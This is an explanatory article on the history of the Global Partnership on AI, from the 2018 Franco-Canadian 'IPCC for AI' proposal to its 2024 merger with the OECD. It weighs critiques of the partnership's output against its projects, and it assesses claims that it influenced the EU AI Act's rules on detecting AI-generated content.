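# The Global Partnership on AI: its record and its 2024 merger with the OECD

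## From a proposed international panel to a partnership, 2018 to 2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was a body of governments and experts that began in June 2020 with the aim of promoting the responsible development and use of AI. In July 2024 its members merged it with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries, and the merged body kept the GPAI name. Whether the partnership achieved much in the four years between is a matter of dispute. ("GPAI" always means the partnership here, and never "general-purpose AI", which shares the abbreviation in EU law.)

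Canada and France led the project, and in 2018 they proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. As Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water explains in *About IPCC*, volunteer authors read the thousands of papers that climate scientists publish each year and summarise the state of knowledge. The IPCC does no research of its own. Under the rules that the IPCC (1998) adopted, outside experts and governments review the drafts, and the reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". The IPCC (2010) later described the information it provides as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

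Governments also approve each IPCC Summary for Policymakers line by line. The full reports behind the summaries need only "acceptance", which means that governments find the text comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated every line. Line-by-line approval gives the summaries much of their political weight, because a government that has agreed to each sentence cannot easily disown the findings later.

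### The Franco-Canadian proposal

French president Emmanuel Macron first proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he released France's national AI strategy, according to United Nations University. That month, Quebec set aside C$5 million to create an international AI organisation in Montreal or attract one there. Canada held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, in 2018 and France in 2019, so the two governments had two years to put the idea on the agenda.

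On 7 June 2018, Canadian and French ministers formally called for an "international study group" that could become a "global point of reference" for research results and best practices on AI. Their proposal, published by Global Affairs Canada as the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention the IPCC. The group would include government experts, scientists, companies and civil society. It would need to be able to work independently, with support from a small permanent structure. A task force would report by the end of the year on how to set it up.

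Five months later, on 12 November 2018, Macron spoke in Paris to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference. He promised to spearhead "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC" during France's G7 presidency (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). He wanted the OECD to support it on innovation and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, to support it on ethics.

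In December 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a mandate for what was by then called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Under the mandate, the panel would produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members", and conduct analysis "to guide AI policy development". It would look at AI from six angles, including scientific advances, economic change, geopolitics and cultural diversity. Its possible themes included privacy, the future of work, justice and public trust in AI.

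### How closely the panel followed its model

Unlike the IPCC, whose rules call for it to stay neutral on policy, the IPAI was meant to guide policy. Its mission was also based on the assumption that countries should adopt AI in a "human-centric" way. Canada and France gave it coordinating work that the IPCC does not do, such as finding gaps between the AI projects of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN.

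The promise of reports at members' request is closer to the IPCC model than it might seem, since IPCC governments also approve the mandates and work plans of their working groups. The larger difference is that the IPAI mandate didn't provide for outside experts and governments to review reports, or for governments to approve the text. The mandate was short, and its drafters may have meant to settle procedure later. But without these steps, a panel report would have had little authority beyond that of its authors.

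Eline Chivot, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, attacked the analogy with the IPCC within days of the announcement, in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*. Chivot accepted that an expert panel suits climate science, "where there is an objective truth", but argued that it could not answer ethical questions or tell countries how much economic disruption to tolerate in return for technological progress. Chivot wanted the G7 to put its effort into joint research instead.

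That objection applies to much of the mandate, because no literature review can settle what a society ought to value. It is weaker where there is evidence to review, for example on which jobs AI changes, and the IPCC itself assesses socio-economic research as well as physics. United Nations University published an argument for an IPAI on the grounds that this kind of work would give governments a solid base of facts and benchmarks, which would help them in a field as complex and uncertain as the climate.

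### Why the United States held out

By the spring of 2019 the proposal had support from every G7 government except the United States. On 16 May the Canadian minister Navdeep Bains and his French counterpart, Cédric O, published a draft declaration for the panel. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) listed Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union as interested. Participants would commit to ten shared values, including human rights, open AI systems and democratic institutions. This requirement was another departure from the model of the IPCC, which any UN member country may join.

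Bains and O planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August, but the launch did not happen. The G7 leaders only "acknowledge" the initiative, "as well as other related initiatives", in their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019).

WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, from early 2020, gives the fullest account of the American objections. The White House saw the body as unnecessary bureaucracy whose excessive caution would slow AI down. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, feared that it "could be too heavy-handed" and thought it would duplicate the OECD's work. O told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". He argued that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model of AI, which uses the technology to control the population.

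The body's recommendations would not have bound any government, and it could not regulate companies, so the American fear of heavy-handedness is hard to explain. Guidelines can still matter without legal force, however. Kay Mathiesen, a scholar of computer ethics at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press, in *US Joins International AI Panel*, that American technology firms might end up following rules developed by the rest of the G7 whether or not Washington took part. If so, staying out would have done little to protect those firms.

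### Why it joined

The Trump administration changed course at the end of May 2020 and agreed to join the partnership. The United States held the G7 presidency that year, and its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, was about to lead a meeting of G7 science and technology ministers. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020), Kratsios conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but said this one mattered as a check on China. He compared it to an American-led effort the year before to agree security standards for 5G networks, which observers widely saw as aimed at the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE.

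The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) cited reports that Beijing was using AI to find and punish people who criticised its handling of Covid-19. Kratsios told Fox News, in *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*, that China would be unable to join because it did not meet the new body's principles. The body, which Canada and France had conceived as a global reference point, thus appealed to Washington partly because it excluded China.

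Kratsios's second reason concerned the body itself. He told Fox News that the earlier plan had been "overly focused on regulation" and had paid too little attention to research and commercialisation. A year of negotiation had changed its scope. He told the Associated Press that "we worked very hard to make it clear" that the partnership would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body". On 28 May the G7 (2020) ministers agreed to launch the partnership, with an initial focus on the response to Covid-19.

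### What changed on the way

Between the December 2018 mandate and the launch, the project gained a new name, a home at the OECD and a new founding text. In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff, a former head of the OECD's science and technology directorate, attributes all three to American influence. He says the name changed because the Trump administration "did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change". The United States also supported basing the body at the OECD, to keep it close to the OECD's own AI work, and suggested the OECD's AI Principles as its foundation.

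The new name came before American membership, although Wyckoff, who was well placed to know, writes that membership led to it. G7 leaders, including the American president, were already using "Global Partnership on AI" at Biarritz in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined. If Washington's dislike of the IPCC was the cause, Canada and France must have dropped the earlier name to win the Americans over. That is plausible, though the claim about motive rests on Wyckoff's account. Canada's industry ministry mentioned the earlier name in its launch release but gave no reason for dropping it.

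The OECD's role also predates the American decision. According to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, Macron announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host a secretariat and that two expert centres, in Paris and Montreal, would support the work. Canada and France were thus addressing American objections well before Kratsios accepted the result.

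The OECD AI Principles are a non-binding standard on trustworthy AI that OECD countries adopted in May 2019, days after Canada and France had published their own draft declaration. They consist of five values and five recommendations to governments. The values are:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human-centred values and fairness;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
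- accountability.

The recommendations cover investment in research, access to data and computing infrastructure, policy and regulation, skills and the labour market, and international cooperation. By the time GPAI launched, more than 40 countries supported the Principles, according to the OECD (2020), and the G20 had based a similar text on them. The United States had endorsed them and did not find them too restrictive. Building GPAI on the Principles meant that it would apply a text the United States already accepted, whereas the IPAI might have written its own.

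Much of the original idea was dropped in these negotiations. The UN later took it up, and its scientific panel issued the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in 2026.

### The body that began work in June 2020

GPAI launched on 15 June 2020. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. India and Singapore were the only countries outside the OECD. The members wanted GPAI "to bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects, a more modest aim than guiding the world's AI policy.

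The structure had five parts, which GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes.

| Part | Who belonged to it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers or deputy ministers of all members | Set the direction, admitted members and took final decisions |
| Steering Committee | Five government and six non-government representatives | Drew up work plans and established working groups |
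| Multistakeholder Experts Group | 100 to 150 experts from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and public bodies | Carried out projects through working groups |
| Secretariat | OECD staff in Paris | Served the Council and the Steering Committee |
| Centres | One institute in Montreal and one in Paris | Supported the experts and their working groups |

The Montreal Centre, CEIMIA, supported the working groups on responsible AI and on data governance. The Paris Centre, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the best-known recruit, co-chaired the group on responsible AI. Science|Business reported hopes that he would give the partnership immediate credibility.

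Members revised GPAI's rules in November 2022. Under the revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), a working group proposed projects, the Steering Committee combined the proposals into a work plan, and government representatives approved it. Experts then carried out the projects. At least three of them led each project and had to approve its output, and the whole Experts Group reviewed it before it went to ministers. The ministers had only to "welcome" and discuss the result, although they could issue recommendations based on it. Governments therefore controlled what the experts studied without having to endorse what they found, and GPAI had no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Each publication carried a disclaimer stating whose views it contained.

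GPAI's 2022 terms still use the IPCC's language. Under them, GPAI assesses "the scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to understanding" AI's impacts, along with "options for adaptation and mitigation". These phrases come almost word for word from the climate panel's description of its own role, and the passage reads like the charter of the panel that Macron had wanted. Two paragraphs later, the terms restrict GPAI to applying AI and the OECD AI Principles rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy", which matches the condition that Kratsios had described in 2020.

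The Centres and the Secretariat were funded separately. Canada's federal government committed up to C$10 million over five years to CEIMIA and GPAI, on top of Quebec's C$5 million (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent*, 2020). The federal government had promised its share when it announced the Montreal Centre in September 2019 (Byrd, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, 2020). The French launch announcement gave no figure for the Paris Centre. The Secretariat depended on voluntary contributions, which the 2022 terms asked members to pay in equal shares, and none of its budget went to the Centres. The experts worked unpaid for roughly six to eight hours a month and had to cover their own travel or find a government or employer to pay for it.

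## The case that GPAI achieved little

GPAI's most detailed critic is Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD official. In a Brookings article published two months after the merger, he writes that GPAI suffered from "a dearth of useful outputs" and became less visible as a result. He blames unreliable funding, a structure that gave Canada and France too much control, and, most fundamentally, an unclear mission.

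### Experts and governments wanted different things

According to Wyckoff, experts joined GPAI expecting to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. But the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy was a job for officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission. These governments wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out policies that governments had already agreed on.

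The experts' own writing supports this account. In 2022, Joanna Shields, who chaired the Experts Group, wrote in the foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* that GPAI's role was to "uphold global accountability and set the standards" for using AI. Two years earlier, Kratsios had told reporters that GPAI would not set standards.

The experts then made 12 recommendations to member governments, on subjects including data protection law and economic regulation. In most of them, the experts asked governments only to "consider" something. One recommendation was to consider the merits of "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which is little help to a government choosing between the two.

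Such a disagreement reduces output in two ways. Experts who expect to advise ministers write policy reports, which nobody uses if ministers wanted something else. Practical tools need engineers, test sites and people to maintain them, but GPAI relied on volunteers. The experts planned 17 projects for 2023. If 100 to 150 experts each gave six to eight hours a month, each project had roughly 35 to 70 hours of expert time a month, less than half of one full-time job. Staff at the Centres added to that, but it is little labour for a project meant to build and test something.

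The experts saw that governments were not taking up enough of their work. Their main request for 2023 was for a stronger relationship with member governments, and they asked each government to adopt a project by joining its steering group or helping to put it into practice. Shields wrote that members needed to trust the experts and listen to them. She rated the projects more highly than Wyckoff did, saying they had produced "useful, practical tools", but she complained about the link with governments two years before he did, and from the experts' side.

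### Control from Montreal and Paris

Wyckoff argues that Canada and France welcomed the OECD's legal and administrative help but wanted an independent institution that they would lead. Their two Centres organised the working groups, so in effect two countries oversaw all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of the results. Institutes elsewhere, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute.

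GPAI depended on goodwill, so it would produce less if governments saw its projects as somebody else's. They would have less reason to nominate their best experts, pay their share or use the results.

Some of the evidence supports Wyckoff. Only Canada, France and the OECD were parties to the agreement under which the OECD hosted the Secretariat (GPAI 2024, the concept note for the merger). The experts' 2022 report names a dozen staff at the Montreal and Paris Centres, including coordinators and project managers. Paid staff who handle a project day to day are likely to shape it more than a volunteer who gives it a few hours a month.

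Formally, however, the two founders had much less power. The Steering Committee drafted the work plan and government representatives approved it. In June 2024 the governments on that committee were India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and neither Canada nor France had a seat. Japan also had its own Centre by then. Other members could therefore have changed what GPAI worked on. If they rarely did, the reason may have been a lack of interest as much as a lack of control.

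### Too little money, and no guarantee of it

To attract members, GPAI's founders let governments expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Wyckoff says that not everyone foresaw the need for funding at first. He adds that it is "nearly impossible" for one government to give money to another, so other members could not easily help pay for the Canadian and French Centres. Uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover and the loss of GPAI's early momentum.

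Wyckoff gives no figures for staff turnover, but it is plausible that uncertain funding increased it. A secretariat that cannot count on next year's contributions will struggle to offer long contracts. When staff leave, volunteer experts lose the people who know their projects.

By a rough calculation, the Secretariat's budget was small. Shortly before the merger, each member's contribution was EUR 54,000 a year, according to GPAI. If all 29 members had paid, the Secretariat would have received about EUR 1.57 million. Wyckoff says a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The euro was worth slightly more than the dollar in 2024, so the Secretariat would have had about a third of his lower figure.

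The actual total may have been smaller, because contributions were voluntary and GPAI did not state how many members paid. If 20 members had paid, for example, the total would have been EUR 1.08 million.

But the comparison also exaggerates the shortage. Wyckoff's figure is for a whole institution, whereas the EUR 1.57 million would have covered only the Secretariat. Canada and France paid for their Centres separately. The Canadian federal government committed up to C$2 million a year, or about US$1.5 million. With the money from Quebec, France and later Japan, GPAI's total funding may not have been far below US$5 million.

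The lack of a guarantee was probably the more serious problem. Canada had promised its federal money for five years, but the Secretariat had no such promise. Its hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one that year. They extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, while they discussed whether to move the Secretariat out of the OECD. This made it very hard for staff to plan projects for 2025.

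### Overlap with the OECD

Lynne Parker, a White House official, warned in January 2020 that GPAI would duplicate the OECD's work. She told WIRED that the OECD already had its AI Principles and a network of AI experts to advise its members. France and Canada replied that the OECD would partly support GPAI, which would complement the OECD's other AI programmes.

Wyckoff's account of the next four years suggests Parker had a point. While GPAI's experts and governments were at odds, he writes, the OECD "filled the vacuum" with help from its own expert network, ONE AI. The OECD produced a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, which underpinned frameworks for managing risk. It started work on defining and tracking AI incidents, and on a collection of tools for problems such as bias in training data. This record then attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect.

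The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use the definition in their rules or guidance, according to de Roucy-Rochegonde's 2025 study for the French think tank Ifri, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* Neither she nor Wyckoff names a GPAI product with comparable reach.

Parker's warning and Wyckoff's account do not quite fit together, though. If the OECD filled a vacuum, then GPAI was not duplicating those products. The overlap lay mostly in people and administration. Of GPAI's 28 member countries, 22 already belonged to the OECD. Both bodies ran networks of experts, and some of the subjects were close:

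| GPAI working groups | ONE AI expert groups |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI | AI risk and accountability |
| Data governance | AI data and privacy |
| Future of work | No direct counterpart |
| Innovation and commercialisation | No direct counterpart |
| No direct counterpart | AI incidents; AI index; AI futures; compute and climate |

GPAI's members came to accept the charge, at least in part. In June 2024 their representatives approved a merger plan intended to reduce "costs and duplication" and avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". The wording is not neutral, because the Secretariat drafted the plan and its staff worked for the OECD. But the members discussed several versions and could have removed those phrases.

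### How much weight Wyckoff's verdict can bear

Wyckoff is not a neutral judge either, because when he contrasts GPAI's record with the OECD's, he is praising work for which he was partly responsible. According to his profile pages, Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff* and OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*, he directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade, until he retired in July 2023. He and his team led the project that produced the AI Principles, and he oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI.

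He also oversaw bodies that the OECD hosted, including GPAI. This role gave him a close view of both organisations, which few other commentators have had. It also gave him a reason to blame the Centres and the founding governments rather than the Secretariat, as his article mostly does.

GPAI's own documents support several of his points, including the experts' frustration, Canada and France's special position, and the overlap with the OECD. His claims about staff turnover and resentment among other members depend on his word. He also makes small errors, such as placing Canada's G7 presidency in 2017 and France's in 2018, each a year too early.

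The bigger weakness is that Wyckoff does not discuss a single GPAI report or tool. He is an experienced insider, but he does not show how he concluded that there was "a dearth of useful outputs". He has also written more kindly about GPAI since. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three co-authors, argues that some duplication among AI bodies is useful because it allows governments to try several approaches and see which succeed. It also credits research by "groups like the OECD and GPAI" with helping governments to reach agreement faster.

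Few independent critics have assessed GPAI directly. De Roucy-Rochegonde comes closest. She writes that GPAI "is regularly criticized" for a lack of universality, representativeness and effectiveness, and refers to its "slow progress", but she does not name the critics or examine any projects. She attributes the criticism partly to GPAI's lack of binding agreements. This does not convincingly explain GPAI's weakness, because she considers the OECD AI Principles very influential even though they are not binding either.

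Other reports that might have evaluated GPAI mention it only briefly. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note that GPAI has carried out research on a range of issues but do not assess the results. In France, the parliamentary office that evaluates science and technology (OPECST) listed GPAI among about ten projects for global AI governance in its *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). It called that number excessive and wanted the UN to take charge. The office did not comment on GPAI's record, but its preference for the UN is notable because France was one of GPAI's two founding countries.

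### The "IPCC for AI" that others built

Macron promised an equivalent of the IPCC, but GPAI never became one. Critics can point to two later bodies as proof that at least part of his idea was feasible.

The UK government, a founding member of GPAI, commissioned the first of these assessments, the International AI Safety Report, at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The report would review the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. GPAI already had more than 100 experts and three years of experience, but the UK gave the job to Yoshua Bengio, whom GPAI still listed among its experts in 2022, with support from the UK's own AI Safety Institute. His team presented an interim report in May 2024, six months after the summit. Pouget and colleagues judged it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of those risks.

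The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the original Franco-Canadian idea. It has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, and first met on 3 March 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel must produce annual reports drawing together existing research on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. It issued a preliminary report in July 2026.

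GPAI's defenders can fairly reply that governments had dropped the IPCC function of reviewing scientific evidence before the partnership began. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* quotes its official mission to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", which does not mention such reviews. It would be unfair to blame the experts for failing at a task their governments had not set them.

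The reply is a weaker defence of the governments themselves. Wyckoff says that Canada and France still meant the Experts Group to "emulate an IPCC for AI", and the 2022 terms of reference kept the climate panel's language about assessing scientific information. When the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created urgent demand for such an assessment, GPAI's members could have asked their experts for one. The UK, a founding member, chose to start afresh, which suggests that it did not see GPAI as the natural place for the work.

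However, the later bodies had better timing, since few governments were asking for a report on advanced AI in 2020. Neither of them copied the IPCC's procedures, either. The UK gave Bengio full editorial control of the safety report, and the UN panel writes its own rules without a plenary of governments above it.

The safety report also weakens one of Wyckoff's explanations for GPAI's lack of output, which is national control. One government alone set the report's procedures and supplied its staff, which is tighter control than Canada and France ever had over GPAI. A substantial report still appeared within months, so national control alone cannot explain a lack of output. The safety report had a narrow question, a clear product and a deadline, and GPAI's working groups often had none of these. This suggests that GPAI's mission was the main problem.

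### A small and mostly rich membership

Despite the word "global" in GPAI's name, 165 of the UN's 193 member states never joined it before the merger. Only six of its member countries were outside the OECD. De Roucy-Rochegonde counts seven members from the Global South.

She also writes that 119 countries take part in none of the main international AI initiatives. The UN's advisory body on AI published almost the same figure in September 2024, finding that 118 countries were outside all seven initiatives it examined. One of the seven was a declaration that GPAI's ministers adopted in 2022. The count is a criticism of all seven initiatives together, and it understates how many countries were outside GPAI.

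The most important country missing from GPAI was China. Pouget and colleagues argue that a body assessing the risks of advanced AI should include, at the very least, the countries most involved in developing it. GPAI could not have met that standard, because China's exclusion was part of its appeal to Washington. The Bletchley Park summit showed that a group including China was possible, at least for a joint statement. China was among the 28 countries that backed the summit's declaration, and GPAI had the same number of members. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 UN member states had seats at the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

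Wyckoff does not share this criticism. He regards the growth of GPAI's membership as its clearest success and argues that small groups of like-minded countries can move quickly and avoid watered-down recommendations. This argument reasonably defends a body like the G7. It is harder to apply to GPAI, which was also fairly small but, in his own judgement, produced few useful outputs.

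## The case that GPAI was worth having

Governments asked GPAI to help put agreed principles into practice. Its defenders point to that role, and to its tools, its network of experts and the range of countries it brought together. In 2022 Shields, the experts' chair, described GPAI as a "convenor and curator of independent opinions".

Most of these defenders worked for GPAI or its Centres, and they also produced most of the evidence. They can show that GPAI published a great deal. They have some evidence that governments and other organisations used the results, but very little that the results changed any law or practice.

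### A wider group of countries

GPAI grew from 15 members in June 2020 to 25 by November 2022 and 29 by March 2024. The newcomers included Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, none of which belongs to the OECD. In his Brookings article, Wyckoff sees this growth as GPAI's clearest success and credits the diplomatic vision of Canada and France. He considers it a considerable achievement at a time when multilateral bodies were under attack.

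GPAI membership gave countries outside the OECD a seat on the same Council as the United States and Japan. India, one of those countries, hosted the annual summit in New Delhi in 2023.

But membership growth is better evidence of GPAI's appeal than of its usefulness. Joining required little of a government, which could attend the summits without ever using a GPAI tool. Shields herself called the 25 members GPAI had in 2022 only a start and wanted more members from the Global South.

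The Montreal Centre, CEIMIA, did some work outside GPAI's member countries. By March 2024 it had funded 12 researchers from Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, Southeast Asia and Oceania. One researcher in residence, Thomas Nkoudou, came from Cameroon, which was not a member. He consulted refugees and aid organisations around Lake Chad about how an institution they trusted might collect and use their data.

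### What the experts and Centres produced

The GPAI experts' annual report of November 2022 reviews 13 projects.

| Working group | Projects | Examples of what it had delivered | Outside use or support reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 4 | Reports on climate and biodiversity; a catalogue of AI tools for pandemics | The UK funded a data catalogue for cutting emissions |
| Data governance | 3 | A review of data trusts, which manage data on other people's behalf; guides to "data justice" | Twelve organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania piloted the guides |
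| Future of work | 3 | 140 case studies of AI in workplaces; ten principles for fair work | None |
| Innovation and commercialisation | 3 | An online portal to help small businesses adopt AI; a guide to intellectual property | France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal |

This is a respectable list for two and a half years of mostly voluntary work. However, the report defines a project's "impact" as what it delivered, plus its fit with GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals, so a paper on a suitable subject could have an impact even if nobody read it. The working groups supplied the material and a committee of experts edited it, so they were assessing their own work. They were also careless at times. For example, the stated objectives of the project on fair work are copied from a different project.

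CEIMIA's *Activity Report* counted 28 projects and 50 deliverables between 2021 and March 2024, and classed 34 of the deliverables as "applied". A year later, CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* counted 87 outputs since 2021, including 35 in the final year. It valued the projects at C$12.1 million, of which C$4.0 million was seed money and C$8.1 million was to expand them.

These figures include CEIMIA's own projects, such as a study of how to make Quebec's French-language culture easier to find online, and leave out the projects that the Paris Centre supported, so they are not a total for GPAI. The final year also runs nine months past the merger.

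The accounts do weaken Wyckoff's point that other governments could not easily help pay for the Centres' work. CEIMIA lists outside contributions of about C$8.6 million up to March 2024, though four-fifths of this came from two members, the UK (C$5.4 million) and Singapore (C$1.5 million). Foreign governments could evidently fund CEIMIA when they wanted a particular project, perhaps because it is a non-profit organisation and not a government department.

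### Who used the results

According to CEIMIA, more than 60 organisations tested or adopted its projects' results between 2021 and March 2025. That number is hard to interpret, because an organisation that tried a tool once would count the same as one that used it every day.

Individual projects are better evidence. In 2021 GPAI's experts drew up a plan for using AI against climate change, and the UK then paid for the data catalogue they recommended. The result appears to be Weave, an open platform for electricity data that CEIMIA developed with the Centre for AI and Climate, using more than £1.2 million from the UK government. Weave holds over two billion rows of smart-meter readings from more than two million British homes. People in over 40 countries have downloaded data from it, so outsiders are clearly using it, but CEIMIA does not show that anyone has cut emissions as a result.

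Governments also tried out a guide to sharing public data with AI developers. Jigawa State in Nigeria, Türkiye's digital transformation office and Uruguay's e-government agency each ran a pilot, and the project team used the lessons to improve the guide.

#### Registers of public algorithms

Some governments keep public registers that describe the automated systems their departments use to make decisions. Two GPAI working groups set out to help governments build better registers. In spring 2024 they analysed 69 active registers around the world, according to GPAI. Arriagada and Garrido (2024) then worked with the teams behind registers in Chile, the EU and the UK to compare them in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*. GPAI published the project's advice to governments that November in its own *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2024).

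At least two organisations took up the work. In 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology partnered with CEIMIA to improve the template that British public bodies fill in for their register, and to write guidance for them. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, cites GPAI's review in its own transparency tool for public-sector AI.

The British partnership is the stronger evidence because a government department chose to apply the advice to its own system. But the UK had its register before GPAI studied it, so GPAI could have changed only how the register works. CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* describes what the partners hoped to do but gives no results. A template revised because of the recommendations would be good evidence of an effect.

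#### Mentoring for AI developers

The experts' plan for 2023 included a public challenge to find responsible AI products that could reach more users. That year, GPAI began a mentoring programme with much the same aim, called Scaling Responsible AI Solutions. It paired teams building AI products with experts who advised them on issues such as reducing bias and protecting personal data.

In 2024 CEIMIA and Canada's International Development Research Centre extended the programme to West Africa. Forty African mentors took a training course of about ten hours between April and June. By 2025, about 20 of them were running the initiative with the African Centre for Technology Studies, while CEIMIA provided technical support.

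Local mentors took over, which is a good sign because many international training schemes end when the organisers leave. There is less evidence about the products. CEIMIA reports that the teams learned to reduce bias and handle data properly, but it does not describe a product that a team changed on a mentor's advice. CEIMIA also helped run the programme, and no independent evaluation has confirmed its account.

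### What the experts asked governments to change

In their 2022 report, the experts gave four examples of governments working closely with them on projects. The UK took part in three and Singapore in the fourth, which matches the pattern in CEIMIA's accounts. The experts wanted more governments to work with them this way, and on more projects.

Several of their other requests would have cost money or required new rules. They proposed "Grand Challenges", contests that would fund the best responsible AI projects, and suggested budgets from 250,000 to several million (they named no currency). They asked for long-term investment in institutions that hold and share data on behalf of others. They also wanted employers to inform and consult workers about AI systems, and governments to develop ways to measure how AI affects the UN's development goals.

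The Centres tried to match the experts' work more closely to governments' needs. In September 2023 they held the first "innovation workshop" in Montreal, where 19 GPAI experts and 59 government representatives from 18 countries planned projects together. A second workshop, in Paris in May 2024, produced ten project ideas, but only 14 of GPAI's 29 members took part.

### Did GPAI shape the EU's AI Act?

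The most ambitious claim for GPAI's influence concerns a proposal from its social media project. The project first asked social media companies to study whether their recommendation systems drew users towards extremist content. After ChatGPT's release, its members turned to distinguishing AI-generated content from human work.

In October 2023, Knott, Teal, Biecek and colleagues proposed a new legal rule. Before releasing a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT) to the public, an organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output. It would also have to make the detection tool publicly available.

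A year later, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues wrote in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024) that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", had been "influential in shaping" new rules in the EU and the United States. The 17 authors worked at institutions in ten countries and included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher. Whatever the proposal's influence, the collaboration is a good example of what GPAI's network made possible.

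The EU rule is Article 50(2) of the AI Act. It requires providers of generative AI to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It resembles the proposal in an important way, since both make the company that builds the system responsible for detection. But there are also large differences:

| | The 2023 proposal | Article 50(2) |
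|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Demonstrate a reliable detector | Mark the output and make it detectable |
| Proof before release | Required | Not required |
| Public detection tool | Required | Not mentioned |
| Limits | None in the core proposal | Technical feasibility and cost; exemptions for minor edits and some police work |

The timing makes some influence possible. The European Commission's original 2021 draft did not contain this duty, and negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023. By then, other groups were promoting their own solutions, including an industry standard that records where a photo or video came from. In discussing the Act, Knott and colleagues do not identify an official, a draft or an amendment that drew on their proposal. Their proposal was probably one of several efforts with the same aim, and they do not show that the Act would have been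 different without it.

The claim that the proposal influenced American policy is weaker. President Biden's executive order on AI, which asked officials to study ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content, came out on 30 October 2023, only two days after the journal published the proposal, so the published article can hardly have shaped it. The idea may have reached Washington another way, since Bengio and Russell had testified at an earlier Senate hearing that discussed detection, and GPAI had published its own paper on the subject that year. The order did not legally require companies to provide detectors, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

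European policy later moved closer to the original idea. In June 2026 independent experts, working with more than 100 organisations and other stakeholders, completed a voluntary code on how companies can comply with Article 50(2). According to Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), the code generally expects companies to offer free detection tools to the public. This is close to what the GPAI group had wanted, but it does not prove that the code's drafters took the idea from the group.

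The legal scholar Paul Friedl, who wrote the Verfassungsblog article, doubts that detectors should be public by default. He argues that the more widely a detector is available, the more easily malicious users can learn to evade it. Knott and colleagues also expected an "arms race" between detection and evasion, but they thought reliable detectors would still often be available.

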